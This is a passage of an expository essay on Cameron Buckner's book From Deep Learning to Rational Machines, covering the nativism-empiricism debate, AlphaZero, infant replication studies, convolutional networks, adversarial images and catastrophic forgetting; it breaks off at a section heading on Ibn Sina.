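# The Argument of Cameron Buckner's "From Deep Learning to Rational Machines"

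## The dispute over innate knowledge and the book's thesis

Cameron Buckner's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) is a philosophical book about artificial neural networks and an old disagreement over where knowledge comes from. Nativists hold that people can learn what they do only because they have innate concepts, or innate learning systems specialized for particular subjects such as grammar or faces. They are usually also rationalists, who consider reason a more important source of knowledge than observation. Empiricists hold that concepts come from sensory experience through general-purpose learning. Buckner defends a moderate empiricism, which holds that people have no innate ideas but do have several innate general mental capacities, or faculties. He thinks recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made this view much more plausible.

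*From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, NYU Abu Dhabi's notice for an event on the book, lists Buckner as an associate professor at the University of Houston. According to *Cameron J. Buckner*, Veselý's (2025) review in a Czech philosophy journal, he has since moved to the University of Florida, where he holds the Donald F. Cronin chair.

A deep neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a connection strength, or weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights usually start out random. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a method known as gradient descent. After enough repetitions, the network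 may be able to tell dogs from wolves or pick good chess moves. Empiricists find this encouraging because nobody wrote down what a dog looks like or what makes a move good.

The book has seven chapters. The first presents the thesis, and the second surveys deep learning and discusses how to evaluate it fairly. Each of the other five covers one faculty, a philosopher who wrote about it, and the networks engineers have built to do something similar.

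| Chapter | Faculty | Philosopher | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perception | John Locke | Deep convolutional networks, which recognize images |
| 4 | Memory | Ibn Sina | Networks with a store of past episodes, such as the Episodic Controller |
| 5 | Imagination | David Hume | Generative networks, which produce new images and other data |
| 6 | Attention | William James | Transformers, the design behind large language models |
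| 7 | Social cognition | Sophie de Grouchy | Early attempts to model social and moral learning |

### From the blank tablet to a formula

Plato, one of the first nativists, argued in the *Meno* that an enslaved boy with no training in geometry still had knowledge of it. Aristotle gave empiricists their image of the mind by comparing it to the wax tablets that Greek students used for notes and erased by melting the wax. Ibn Sina and Aquinas repeated the comparison, and by the time of Locke and Hume it had become the standard picture of the infant mind. Locke wrote that all ideas come from "sensation or reflection". Hume's Copy Principle is that our simple ideas "in their first appearance" derive from simple sensory impressions.

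The psychologist Gary Marcus, a nativist and a frequent critic of deep learning, has tried to make the slogans exact. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate representational formats (the forms in which a mind can hold information), *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *k* and *r* would be zero and *a* would be minimal, such as a rule for adjusting weights in response to reward. Everything else would come from experience. Marcus takes this to be essentially Locke's view, and he attributes something close to it to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

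Marcus himself points out that no such mind could learn anything. To show that *a* cannot literally be zero, he cites the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning algorithm is best for every problem. Any learner has to prefer some generalizations over others before it sees the data, a preference engineers call an inductive bias. He cites another classic result to show that *r* cannot be zero either. So if empiricism requires these values to be zero, no experiment is needed to show that it is false. Buckner thinks this should make us suspicious of the definition. He quotes the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis, who complain that on such a reading "there aren't really any empiricists". Even the behaviorists, who tried to explain behavior by conditioning alone, had to assume innate needs, senses and reflexes for the conditioning to work on.

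### Innate faculties without innate ideas

Buckner replies that Locke and Hume were talking about ideas. Locke's infant has no ideas before experience, but it already has the ability to receive, remember, compare and combine them. Hume relies on the faculty of imagination throughout. On this position, which Buckner calls origin empiricism, the mind's first ideas all come from the senses, but the faculties that work on them may be innate.

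Some nativists regard this as a dodge. In a 1988 critique of neural networks that Buckner quotes, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accused Hume of "cheating" when he appealed to the imagination. They read him as an associationist, someone who explains thought by the links that form between ideas, and held that an associationist can't rely on a further mental power to do the hard part of the explaining. Buckner answers that Hume never accepted this restriction. The Copy Principle restricts only where simple ideas come from, so Hume can consistently appeal to the imagination as long as that faculty can work without innate ideas.

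This seems right as a reading of the principle. Hume scholars also disagree about whether he thought of faculties as real parts of the mind or only as a way of speaking about associations. Buckner sides with those who read Hume as a realist who infers the faculties from observation, as an anatomist infers the function of an organ. But even if Hume is entitled to posit an imagination, he still needs to explain how it works, and neither he nor Locke had an explanation. Buckner concedes that empiricists have often appealed to something like magic at this point. He hopes that neural networks can now supply the missing mechanism by showing how a physical system without innate ideas performs the operations that Locke and Hume could not explain.

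This is also why Buckner revises the Copy Principle. Read literally, it makes a concept a duplicate of a sensation, which most concepts are not. He replaces it with the Transformation Principle, according to which the mind's simple concepts first arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions". A transformation is an operation that changes the structure of its input, as the successive layers of a network do. These operations must not start out specialized for any one subject, such as faces, tribes or biological kinds, but they can become specialized through learning.

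The principle's content depends almost entirely on the phrase "domain-general." If the principle allowed any transformation, it would exclude nothing. An innate procedure could take in a patch of color and output the axioms of Euclid, and a nativist would gladly accept that.

### A dispute about degrees

Following Laurence and Margolis, Buckner therefore reframes the dispute around this distinction. Both sides accept that the mind starts with a lot of structure and learns most of its concepts. Empiricists think this structure consists of a few general-purpose systems used over and over. Nativists think it also includes innate concepts, or special-purpose learning systems that evolved to solve particular problems.

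The narrower the range of inputs a system responds to, the more domain-specific it is. Buckner's example is an innate prey detector that responds only to flies and controls only a darting tongue. A memory store that can record any experience is at the other extreme. Buckner admits that between these extremes, how domain-specific a system is depends on how one counts inputs, and he gives no rule for counting them.

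Buckner places views about innate knowledge on a continuum. Plato and the early Fodor are at the nativist end, holding that nearly every simple concept is innate, including CARBURETOR and QUARK, though Buckner suspects Fodor was at least partly trolling. Noam Chomsky's linguistics, in its most expansive period, posited perhaps hundreds of innate grammatical principles. Laurence and Margolis list 29 likely subjects for innate concepts or learning systems, including tools, disease, kinship and number. The "core knowledge" school in developmental psychology posits only a handful of broad innate concepts like OBJECT, AGENT, CAUSE and NUMBER. Chomsky's later work posits even less, perhaps one language-specific operation that joins structures together. The empiricist end is an extreme reading of Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", on which only computation and data matter. Buckner's own view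 lies between this reading and core knowledge.

The continuum is awkward for Buckner because it leaves moderate nativists and moderate empiricists quite close together. Marcus says that much of what nativists consider innate consists of learning mechanisms, not specific knowledge, and he leaves open how many of these are domain-general. Buckner grants that one referee's "slightly nativist" might be another's "mostly empiricist", but he thinks the two sides still differ in practice. Nativists in AI want to hand-code some knowledge in symbols, guided by theories of child development, while empiricists want to shape the network and let it learn the knowledge.

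### What AlphaZero started with

Marcus's formula comes from a paper about game-playing programs, which are a good test of the distinction. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced in *Nature* that its program AlphaGo Zero had mastered the board game Go "without human knowledge" and "starting *tabula rasa*". Buckner calls the program AlphaZero, the name of its more general successor, which DeepMind described that December. The two programs differ in ways that bear on the argument.

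Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain how AlphaZero learns. A network with weights θ takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move, **p**, together with a value *v*, its estimate of how the game will end. A separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, then looks ahead. It plays out many simulated continuations, favoring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often, and arrives at a revised set of move probabilities, **π**. The program plays both sides of a game in this way and scores the result *z* as −1, 0 or +1. Gradient descent then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

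l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the network's predicted result is wrong, and the second when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third keeps the weights small. In effect, the network learns to predict immediately what the search found slowly, and its better predictions improve the next search. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it played a hundred games against Stockfish and lost none.

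Marcus denies that any of these programs was a blank slate. DeepMind's programmers put in the tree search by hand and gave the network's layers a structure suited to Go. AlphaGo Zero also exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. The programs started with the rules and the layout of the board.

Buckner's standard gives these parts different weight. Tree search is innate machinery, but it is compatible with origin empiricism if it applies just as well to many other domains. He concedes that layers fitted to the Go board are "more suspect", because someone chose them with one task in mind. But he adds that every layer must have some size, and that such a number is very different from the innate knowledge that rationalists used to defend.

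AlphaZero helps him on both counts. Silver and colleagues used the same search, the same network architecture and almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They also dropped the symmetry trick, which does not work in chess. But three board games are a narrow sample of domains, and only the learning procedure is general, not the player it produces. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. An origin empiricist can accept this, since general equipment is supposed to yield specialized knowledge. AlphaZero is still far from human, though, because a person learns all three games with one mind.

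The rules are harder to explain away, and Buckner's first chapter does not discuss them. They are specific to chess, and AlphaZero's search could not look even one move ahead without them. A defender might say that the rules belong to the environment, since human beginners are taught them too, and that AlphaZero learned the strategy. This is partly right, since Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero rediscovered the twelve most common human openings by itself, but a human beginner has to learn the rules as well as the strategy.

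Marcus adds a comparison with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which had no rules, no tree search and no game-specific input beyond the screen, the score and the joystick moves. He suspects that it would have failed at Go, and infers that the extra structure explains part of the later success. The suspicion is plausible, though he had no experiment to support it. If he is right, then tree search helps, which Buckner can accept.

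### The DoGMA

Buckner calls his positive proposal the DoGMA, for Domain-General Modular Architecture. He rules out any appeal to innate ideas or concepts and commits to deriving all knowledge of particular domains from experience, through several active faculties that work together and have domain-general inductive biases. In engineering terms, this means building an agent from multiple semi-independent networks, each with its own wiring or learning algorithm, that play the roles of faculties such as memory, imagination and attention.

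Readers of this literature associate the word "module" with Fodor, whose modules each handle one kind of input and cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. Buckner drops most of this and requires little more than that a module perform a distinctive operation and share more information internally than with its neighbors. Two modules may overlap in the brain. He also leaves the list of faculties open, and allows that memory and imagination, for instance, may turn out to be two aspects of one thing. His proposal still excludes the radical empiricist's single master algorithm and the hybrids that Marcus recommends, in which programmers combine networks with hand-written symbolic rules.

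The name "DoGMA" is partly a joke at empiricism's expense, and Buckner also means it as a warning. He presents the DoGMA as an empirical hypothesis, worth keeping only as long as it fits the evidence and supports fruitful research.

### The evidence from infants

The best-known evidence against it comes from infant psychology. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes the strongest version of the core-knowledge hypothesis, which holds that babies have early-emerging concepts, with distinct systems for physics, psychology, number and space. Researchers typically show infants an event that breaks some regularity, such as an object hovering in midair, and time how long they look. They take longer looking as a sign that the infant expected something else.

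Buckner complains that critics of deep learning write as if this case were almost beyond dispute. Empiricist psychologists have rival explanations of the same findings, which he often prefers, and several famous results have failed to replicate. He also suspects the critics of "anthropofabulation", his term for measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human performance. One of the failed replications he cites concerns a 2007 study that seemed to show two-year-olds tracking another person's false belief. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, a team that included two of the original authors tested 160 children with the original materials. Even when the agent's beliefs made no difference, only about half of the children looked toward the place where the agent was about to act, so the method is not much use for testing whether children track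 beliefs.

Since the book appeared, much larger studies have come out of ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories that repeats well-known experiments on a large scale. Its first project had confirmed that babies prefer the sing-song speech that adults direct at them. The next three went badly for the original findings:

- Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, asked whether people's glances anticipate what an agent will do differently when the agent knows something and when it does not. The glances of 703 adults did; those of 521 toddlers did not.
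- *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) repeated a study in which babies preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who got in the way. The analysis covered 567 infants from 37 laboratories, some of whom saw a comparison version in which the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down. Among those who saw the social version, 49.34% preferred the helper, which is no different from chance.
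- Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, returned to a 1999 experiment by Marcus himself.

In the 1999 experiment, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as *ga ti ti*, and then heard new syllables that either kept the pattern or broke it. In each of three versions, at least 15 of the 16 infants attended longer to the broken pattern. Marcus concluded that infants learn abstract rules over variables, which he thought simple neural networks could not do. Visser and colleagues analyzed 650 infants from 30 laboratories and found no difference in attention. They calculated that the data are about thirty times more probable if there is no effect than if there is one. They used different syllables from the 1999 experiment, but they cite a recent Dutch study that used the original syllables and also found no effect.

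These results support only limited conclusions. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, warn that a null result may reflect the method rather than the infant, and they cannot rule out some effect of the pandemic on the helper study. None of the four projects tested what infants know about objects or number, which is central to the core-knowledge hypothesis. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, did test number and solidity by measuring pupil dilation. They found no clear effect, but 21 babies are too few to settle much. Nor does the absence of an ability at seven months show that children later learn it, because it could develop through maturation instead.

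The 1999 experiment supported Marcus's claim that infants represent symbolic variables, the *r* in his formula. It was not evidence for core knowledge in the narrow sense, because a rule that fits any syllables is about as domain-general as a rule can be. The evidence for Marcus's claim is weaker now, as is the evidence for claims about early social understanding. The case for nativism about physical objects is about as strong as it was when Buckner wrote.

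### Whether anyone could test the thesis

If the DoGMA is an empirical hypothesis, it should be possible to say what would count against it. Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, doubt that Buckner has said enough. They admire the book and expect his view to be subtler than its formalized rivals. But he never states it formally, even though he discusses Marcus's formal statement, and without one they find it hard to derive predictions or evaluate the proposal rigorously. They think he should have placed the DoGMA in Marcus's framework or, more likely, built a new one.

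They are probably right about the second option. In Marcus's terms, the DoGMA would have *k* at zero and both *a* and *r* well above zero. But Marcus defines each variable to include both domain-specific and domain-general items, so his formula cannot distinguish between the two, and Buckner's position depends on that distinction. The formula would need some measure of generality, which leads back to the question of how to count inputs.

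Buckner proposes a test of the dispute. Engineers could build some agents on nativist principles, with abstract knowledge programmed in by hand, and others on empiricist principles, with only general capacities for learning. They could then compare which agents are more successful or more human-like on a range of important tasks. But someone must first sort the agents into the two groups, and AlphaZero shows how hard this can be. Its victory would support empiricism if the rules of chess are part of the environment, but less clearly if they are innate knowledge.

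A more modest version of the test avoids the sorting by removing a domain-specific part from a single system and seeing what happens. DeepMind came close to doing this when it turned AlphaGo Zero into AlphaZero, dropping the symmetry trick and the search settings tuned to Go. Silver and colleagues report that the more general program beat a version of the older one at Go by 60 games to 40. DeepMind also changed several other things at the same time, so the result is suggestive at best. Still, this kind of evidence could move a reasonable person along the continuum, and we can interpret it without a formal definition of empiricism.

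Such results show that a network can manage without innate concepts, but it might do so in a way that no brain does. To reach a conclusion about people, Buckner needs the network and the brain to share the structure that produces a given ability. He borrows the philosopher Catherine Stinson's account of this, which requires both to be instances of one abstract kind of mechanism. He has to show this separately for each faculty.

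Buckner will count the book a success if readers come away thinking it is an open question whether human-like AI requires innate domain-specific structure. An informal thesis and some good examples are enough for that modest goal. But he also says that the DoGMA is the best hope for modeling rational cognition in AI. Rushing and Herrmann's objection holds against this stronger claim until someone supplies the measure of generality.

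## Perception: Locke on abstraction and networks that recognize images

Buckner's evidence is best for perception. Veselý finds the empirical case strongest in the book's chapter on it and weaker in each later chapter. The philosophical problem comes from Locke. People see only particular triangles, each with its own size and angles, so if all ideas come from experience, it is hard to explain where the general idea of a triangle comes from.

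Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley, a later empiricist, took him to mean a mental picture with contradictory features. He asked whether children must tack together countless inconsistencies before they can talk about their "sugar-plums and rattles". In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner argues that Locke had an insight but lacked the mathematics to express it.

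### Four accounts of abstraction

The article describes four accounts of how a mind gets from particulars to general ideas, and the book, according to Veselý, also distinguishes four and treats them as complementary. The article's four are:

- **Subtraction.** The mind leaves out whatever is irrelevant to being a triangle. This is the usual reading of Locke, but he doesn't explain how the mind knows what to leave out.
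- **Composition.** The mind builds the idea from simpler parts, such as three lines and three corners. But lines come in all lengths and corners in all positions, so Locke's problem returns for the parts.
- **Representation.** Berkeley and Hume thought that we reason about one particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. The mind then has to pick suitable examples, which Hume put down to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".
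- **Invariance.** A general property is whatever survives a given set of changes. The number of coins on a table, for instance, stays the same in whatever order you count them. This works in mathematics, but no visible feature stays the same across all chairs.

Buckner's synthesis, transformational abstraction, relaxes the requirement of invariance. The mind only has to become more tolerant of changes that don't matter to the category, rather than find a feature that never changes. Engineers call the properties that vary in these ways nuisance variables. They include size, position and rotation in vision, and pitch and duration in hearing. The same few variables make nearly every category harder to recognize, so a general-purpose method of handling them might work.

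He explains the remedy geometrically, treating every view of an object as a point in a space where views that look alike lie close together. A front view of a cat may then lie closer to a front view of a dog than to a rear view of the same cat. All the views of cats together form a region, or manifold. The neuroscientists James DiCarlo, Davide Zoccolan and Nicole Rust compare the manifolds of different categories to sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. To recognize cats, a brain or a network has to transform the space until the sheets unfold and a simple boundary can separate cats from dogs.

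On this reading, Locke's general idea of a triangle is a region of the transformed space rather than a picture. The region includes equilateral and scalene triangles without depicting either. Buckner can also define abstraction by degrees. For a given set of tasks, one representation is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation in those tasks.

### Inside a convolutional network

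Deep convolutional networks are built to do this unfolding. The design goes back to 1962, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two types of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells responded to an edge at one position and angle, while complex cells responded to the same edge over a range of positions. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima modeled both types of cell in a network called Neocognitron, which learned to recognize handwritten digits.

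A modern network begins with a filter, a small grid of weights that it slides across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results, so the total is high where the image matches the filter's pattern. A threshold then turns negative totals into zeros. The network then pools the totals, passing on only the largest in each group of neighbors.

For example, a row of seven pixels, where 0 is dark and 9 is bright, might contain a bright bar two pixels wide. A filter with weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbor, so it gives a high number at the bar's left edge, where dark turns to bright. Pooling then takes the largest number in each group of three filter outputs.

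| Step | Bar in first position | Bar one pixel to the right | Bar two pixels to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0 0 9 9 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 9 9 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 9 9 0 |
| After the filter | 0 9 0 −9 0 0 | 0 0 9 0 −9 0 | 0 0 0 9 0 −9 |
| After the threshold | 0 9 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 9 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 9 0 0 |
| After pooling | 9 0 | 9 0 | 0 9 |

Moving the bar by one pixel changes the filter's output but not the pooled output, which still shows that there is an edge but no longer its exact position. Moving the bar by two pixels shifts the edge into the next group, so the pooled output changes too. A single pooling step therefore tolerates only small shifts, but a second step that took the larger of the two pooled numbers would give 9 in all three cases.

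The networks are deep so that later layers can build on the results of earlier ones. The filters in the second layer work on the pooled results of the first, so they can combine edges into corners even when the edges' exact positions vary. Later layers combine corners into shapes and shapes into objects. Engineers fix the sizes and the order of operations, and training sets the filters' weights.

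Sharing one filter across the image also leaves far fewer weights to learn. Connecting each of the seven pixels to each of the six filter outputs separately would take 42 weights, whereas the filter uses the same two everywhere. Buckner grants that a shallow network with enough units could in principle approximate any continuous function, but it doesn't follow that anyone could in practice train one to do what a deep network does.

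Buckner thinks pooling is the mechanism Locke lacked. It leaves out irrelevant detail using an operation simple enough for neurons, and nobody has to give the network a definition. His main example in 2018 was the chair, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks had used decades earlier to show what AI could not recognize. By 2018 several convolutional networks could label chairs in cluttered photographs with 50 to 70% accuracy. That figure is now out of date, but it was enough to show that Brooks's problem could be solved without hand-written rules.

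The solution is only partial, because the photographs came with labels. When people label a hundred different views "chair", they determine which differences the network should ignore, and how a mind determines this is a large part of what Locke needed to explain. Networks that learn without labels, by predicting hidden or future parts of their input, would make a better case. Buckner also doubts that a convolutional network could discover highly abstract properties such as number or logical validity without further components.

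### Whether invariance is innate knowledge

A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere in an image, which builds in the assumption that a thing stays the same kind of thing when it moves. Engineers call this assumption translational invariance. LeCun did much to develop these networks. In a public debate at New York University in 2017, Marcus argued that this work, LeCun's most famous, was inconsistent with his empiricism because it had an innate assumption built in. Marcus pointed out that LeCun and his coauthors had described the assumption in 1989 as "a priori knowledge of the task".

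As with AlphaZero's tree search, Buckner answers that origin empiricism allows the assumption of translational invariance as long as it applies by default to many kinds of input. Convolutional networks also handle sound, divided into slices of time, and board positions in Go. He contrasts this assumption with Descartes and Leibniz's view that our innate idea of space contains practically all of Euclid's geometry. Translational invariance implies far less about space, and it is also useful for nonspatial data.

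This is a good reply to the charge that LeCun built in knowledge of particular things. The assumption still isn't neutral, though, because it helps when position is irrelevant but gets in the way of tasks like reading a number, whose value depends on the order of its digits.

Newer networks have made the dispute less important. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. They have much less built in about position than convolutional networks do, but they usually beat them on undistorted photographs in the tests used in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026). They tend to need more training data, but a network can evidently learn most of what Marcus accused LeCun of building in. LeCun seemed to say in the debate that ideally a network would learn it. Buckner reads the remark more narrowly, as a wish for a design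 closer to the brain's.

### From a network to a mind

A network that learns to recognize chairs is enough to refute the claim that no system without innate ideas could do so, but not to show that people do it the same way.

Buckner relies on several philosophers of science for that stronger conclusion. Gualtiero Piccinini treats a network as a hypothesis about which aspects of the brain's organization produce an ability, and requires that the brain actually has those aspects. Stinson calls the abstract kind of mechanism that the network and the brain must share a "generic mechanism". If they do share one, what we learn about the network from this mechanism should also hold for the brain, even where nobody has checked.

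Buckner proposes to explain vision with a family of models that alternate linear operations, which detect features, with nonlinear ones, which add tolerance for variation. Supporting this proposal, networks and monkeys seem to extract similar features at comparable stages of processing. But the anatomy is messier than Hubel and Wiesel supposed. Later researchers confirmed their two patterns of firing but did not find two matching patterns of wiring, so the models' filters and pooling units don't correspond neatly to two types of cell.

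Buckner thinks the generic description survives this, and it probably does, but partly because it is so loose. Nearly every neural network alternates linear and nonlinear steps, including the shallow ones that he says are worse at abstraction. The argument therefore depends on more detailed similarities. Buckner reports a setback on this point from a 2018 study, in which rhesus monkeys' performance on individual images predicted human performance better than the networks' performance did.

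Lisa Miracchi's approach is meant to be useful even to philosophers who think perception requires consciousness, or something else that no machine has. She asks for three models. An agent model is a theory of the mental ability itself, such as how people sort objects by sight. A basis model describes the artificial system in computational or physical terms, such as its filters and pooling. A generative model connects the two by explaining how the features in the basis model make a difference to the ability. Buckner says generative models are still largely missing.

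Buckner considers the networks at best "slivers of rational agents" rather than minds. They have no bodies, developmental histories or social lives. It would make no sense to give AlphaGo a medal for beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, because AlphaGo does not care whether it wins.

### Images that fool networks

The best-known evidence that networks and people see differently comes from adversarial examples, images designed to make a network fail. In the most famous case, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues began with a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the network classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In another experiment, a pair of glasses with a printed pattern caused a face-recognition network to identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. Such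 images often fool other networks too, even ones with different designs and training data.

Goodfellow's group worried that networks had built a "Potemkin village", a facade that holds up only for ordinary images. A related objection is that networks transfer poorly to new kinds of data. Veselý, summarizing the book, writes that people, by contrast, generalize easily from a few examples. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner answers the objection from adversarial examples but sets radical transfer aside as an open empirical question.

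One of his answers is that the comparison with people is unfair. A network usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that an image shows nothing. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone gave people the network's task by showing them images that look like nonsense but that networks label with confidence, and asking them to guess the machine's label from a set of options. People did this well above chance. Buckner suggests that the networks register what an image looks like but can't yet judge whether it really is that thing, as people do when they see that an inkblot looks like a duck but don't take it for one.

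His other answer is that the network may not be making a mistake. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial images and found that the networks could still classify ordinary photographs well. When they removed the features that made networks vulnerable, the networks became harder to fool but also less accurate on ordinary photographs. Networks seem to respond to patterns that people can't perceive but that do predict what is in a picture.

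In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) connects this result to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green", yet only "green" seems suitable for predictions. W. V. O. Quine replied that evolution has made us notice properties that are useful for prediction, but that gives us no reason to think the properties we miss are useless. A network might pick up some of these properties, which could help explain its success at problems such as protein folding.

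Buckner cautions that a pattern can be useful for prediction and still be an artifact, like the flare that a bright light leaves in a photograph. The flare carries information about where the light is, but nothing in the scene has that shape. He argues that researchers need a theory of such artifacts before they can say which of the features a network detects exist in the world.

His two answers don't fit together easily. If people can guess a network's labels, the network has something in common with human perception. But a network that relies on patterns people can't perceive is worse evidence about how people form general ideas, though it may be a very good classifier. In the 2018 article, Buckner responds by limiting the model to explaining how mammals separate categories in natural conditions. It need not predict their response to doctored images, just as a theory of grammar need not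 predict the errors of someone who is short of oxygen. This is reasonable for panda images with calculated noise added, but it doesn't help with blur or poor contrast, which are common in nature.

### Fair comparisons

These replies rest on a more general complaint about double standards, which Buckner illustrates with examples from animal psychology. Some researchers compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees tested by strangers behind Plexiglas, then attributed the difference in results to a difference in minds. Buckner defines anthropofabulation as an inflated picture of human performance combined with the assumption that the human way of doing something is the standard for everyone.

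Buckner challenges the charge that networks are "black boxes". Much research suggests that when people explain their decisions, they are often wrong about the real causes. Engineers tried to find out what a unit in a network detects by searching for the image that activates it most. They got strange hybrids such as "pig-snails", which made the networks seem alien. When other researchers did the same with neurons in a living monkey, the images were just as strange.

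*Anthropocentric bias* (2024) extends this argument to language models. It warns that critics trying to avoid seeing human qualities in machines can end up with the opposite bias. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the converse point in her newsletter piece *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Tests designed for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for a machine, which can sometimes pass by memorizing answers or finding a shortcut. Buckner's complaint is fair, but it only removes bad reasons for thinking that networks differ from us. It gives no positive reason to think that they are similar, as he acknowledges.

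The worry about shifting standards may also explain why Buckner asks whether networks can model rational decisions rather than whether they are intelligent. He objects that critics who demand "real" or "genuine" intelligence can raise the bar whenever a machine clears it. They can do the same with "rationality", but he divides that into more definite questions about which evidence led the agent to its decision and whether the decision was correct or trustworthy. According to Buckner, empiricists also tend to judge a mental process by how well it works in a particular environment, while rationalists ask whether it follows rules such as those of logic. By the empiricist standard, a perceptual judgment can be rational even if nobody can state a rule behind it, though one must always specify the environment.

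### How far networks and people agree now

High accuracy alone does not show that a network recognizes objects as people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that the evidence for this similarity is remarkably weak. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes their proposal to subject the claim to tests it would probably fail if it were false. Comparing errors is one way to do this, because two observers who are both usually right may still misidentify different images.

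Xu and colleagues made such a comparison with an existing collection of distorted photographs, which people and networks had to sort into 16 categories. It has 65 conditions, each a particular strength of one distortion, such as blur or noise, with four people per condition. They first worked out how hard each condition is for people:

Δ = (l₁ − l₀) / s₀

Here l₁ and l₀ are people's average accuracy on the distorted and undistorted images, converted to log-odds, and s₀ is the spread of scores on the undistorted images. A more negative Δ means a harder condition. This measure let them compare different distortions at similar levels of difficulty and leave out images so degraded that people were only guessing.

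They then measured whether a network and a person got the same images wrong, and whether their wrong answers matched. They divided each network's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another, so a score of 1 would mean that a network agrees with a person as much as another person does.

On moderately difficult images, convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did, although transformers are usually more accurate on clear images. On very difficult images, the transformers agreed with people more. Under heavy blur or noise, convolutional networks hardly agreed with people about which images were hard. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistent, with high agreement at both levels of difficulty. But no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

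This evidence is mixed for Buckner. The networks on which he based his account of perception resemble people only within a limited range, and blur can occur without anyone trying to fool them. Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may rely heavily on texture, which usually goes along with shape until a distortion separates them. If so, networks and people may agree on some of the easier images while using different cues. The success of models that also learn from text suggests that knowledge of meaning may help perception. The DoGMA can accommodate this because its modules share information.

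The models in the study, such as VGG, CLIP and BLIP, are several years old, so newer ones may do better. Xu and colleagues also can't say how much of the difference between model families comes from design and how much from training. It would help the empiricist's case if most of it came from training, since human-like perception would then depend more on experience than on having exactly the right built-in structure.

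## Memory and imagination: Ibn Sina, Hume and networks that store and generate

A network that has learned to recognize chairs has no record of any particular chair, because each training photograph leaves only a slight change in the network's weights. People remember single events as well as general patterns, and they can picture things they have never seen. In an interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 142 Cameron Buckner* (2022), Buckner describes memory and imagination as solutions to computational problems that brains and networks share. Memory protects what a system has already learned, and imagination prepares it for situations unlike those in its past.

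### Why new learning erases old

A network that learns a second task often loses its ability to perform the first, a problem known as catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same weights serve both tasks, and gradient descent corrects only the errors on the current examples.

A single unit with two inputs is enough to show this. Its output is the first input times weight w₁ plus the second times weight w₂, and both weights start at zero. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 1. In task B, only the first input is 1 and the output should be 0. The table shows what happens when gradient descent removes the error on one task at a time.

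| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output for A (should be 1) | Output for B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After training on B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After A again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| After B again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Learning B spoils A, even though weights of 0 and 1 would satisfy both tasks. If training keeps alternating, the weights approach that solution.

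An animal can't repeat its old experiences, but it can store them. Buckner relies on a 1995 proposal by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly that the brain has two learning systems. One, centered on the hippocampus, quickly records single episodes, and the other, in the cortex, slowly learns general patterns. Replaying old episodes among new ones gives the cortex mixed training, which prevents new learning from interfering with old.

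### Ibn Sina on what to keep

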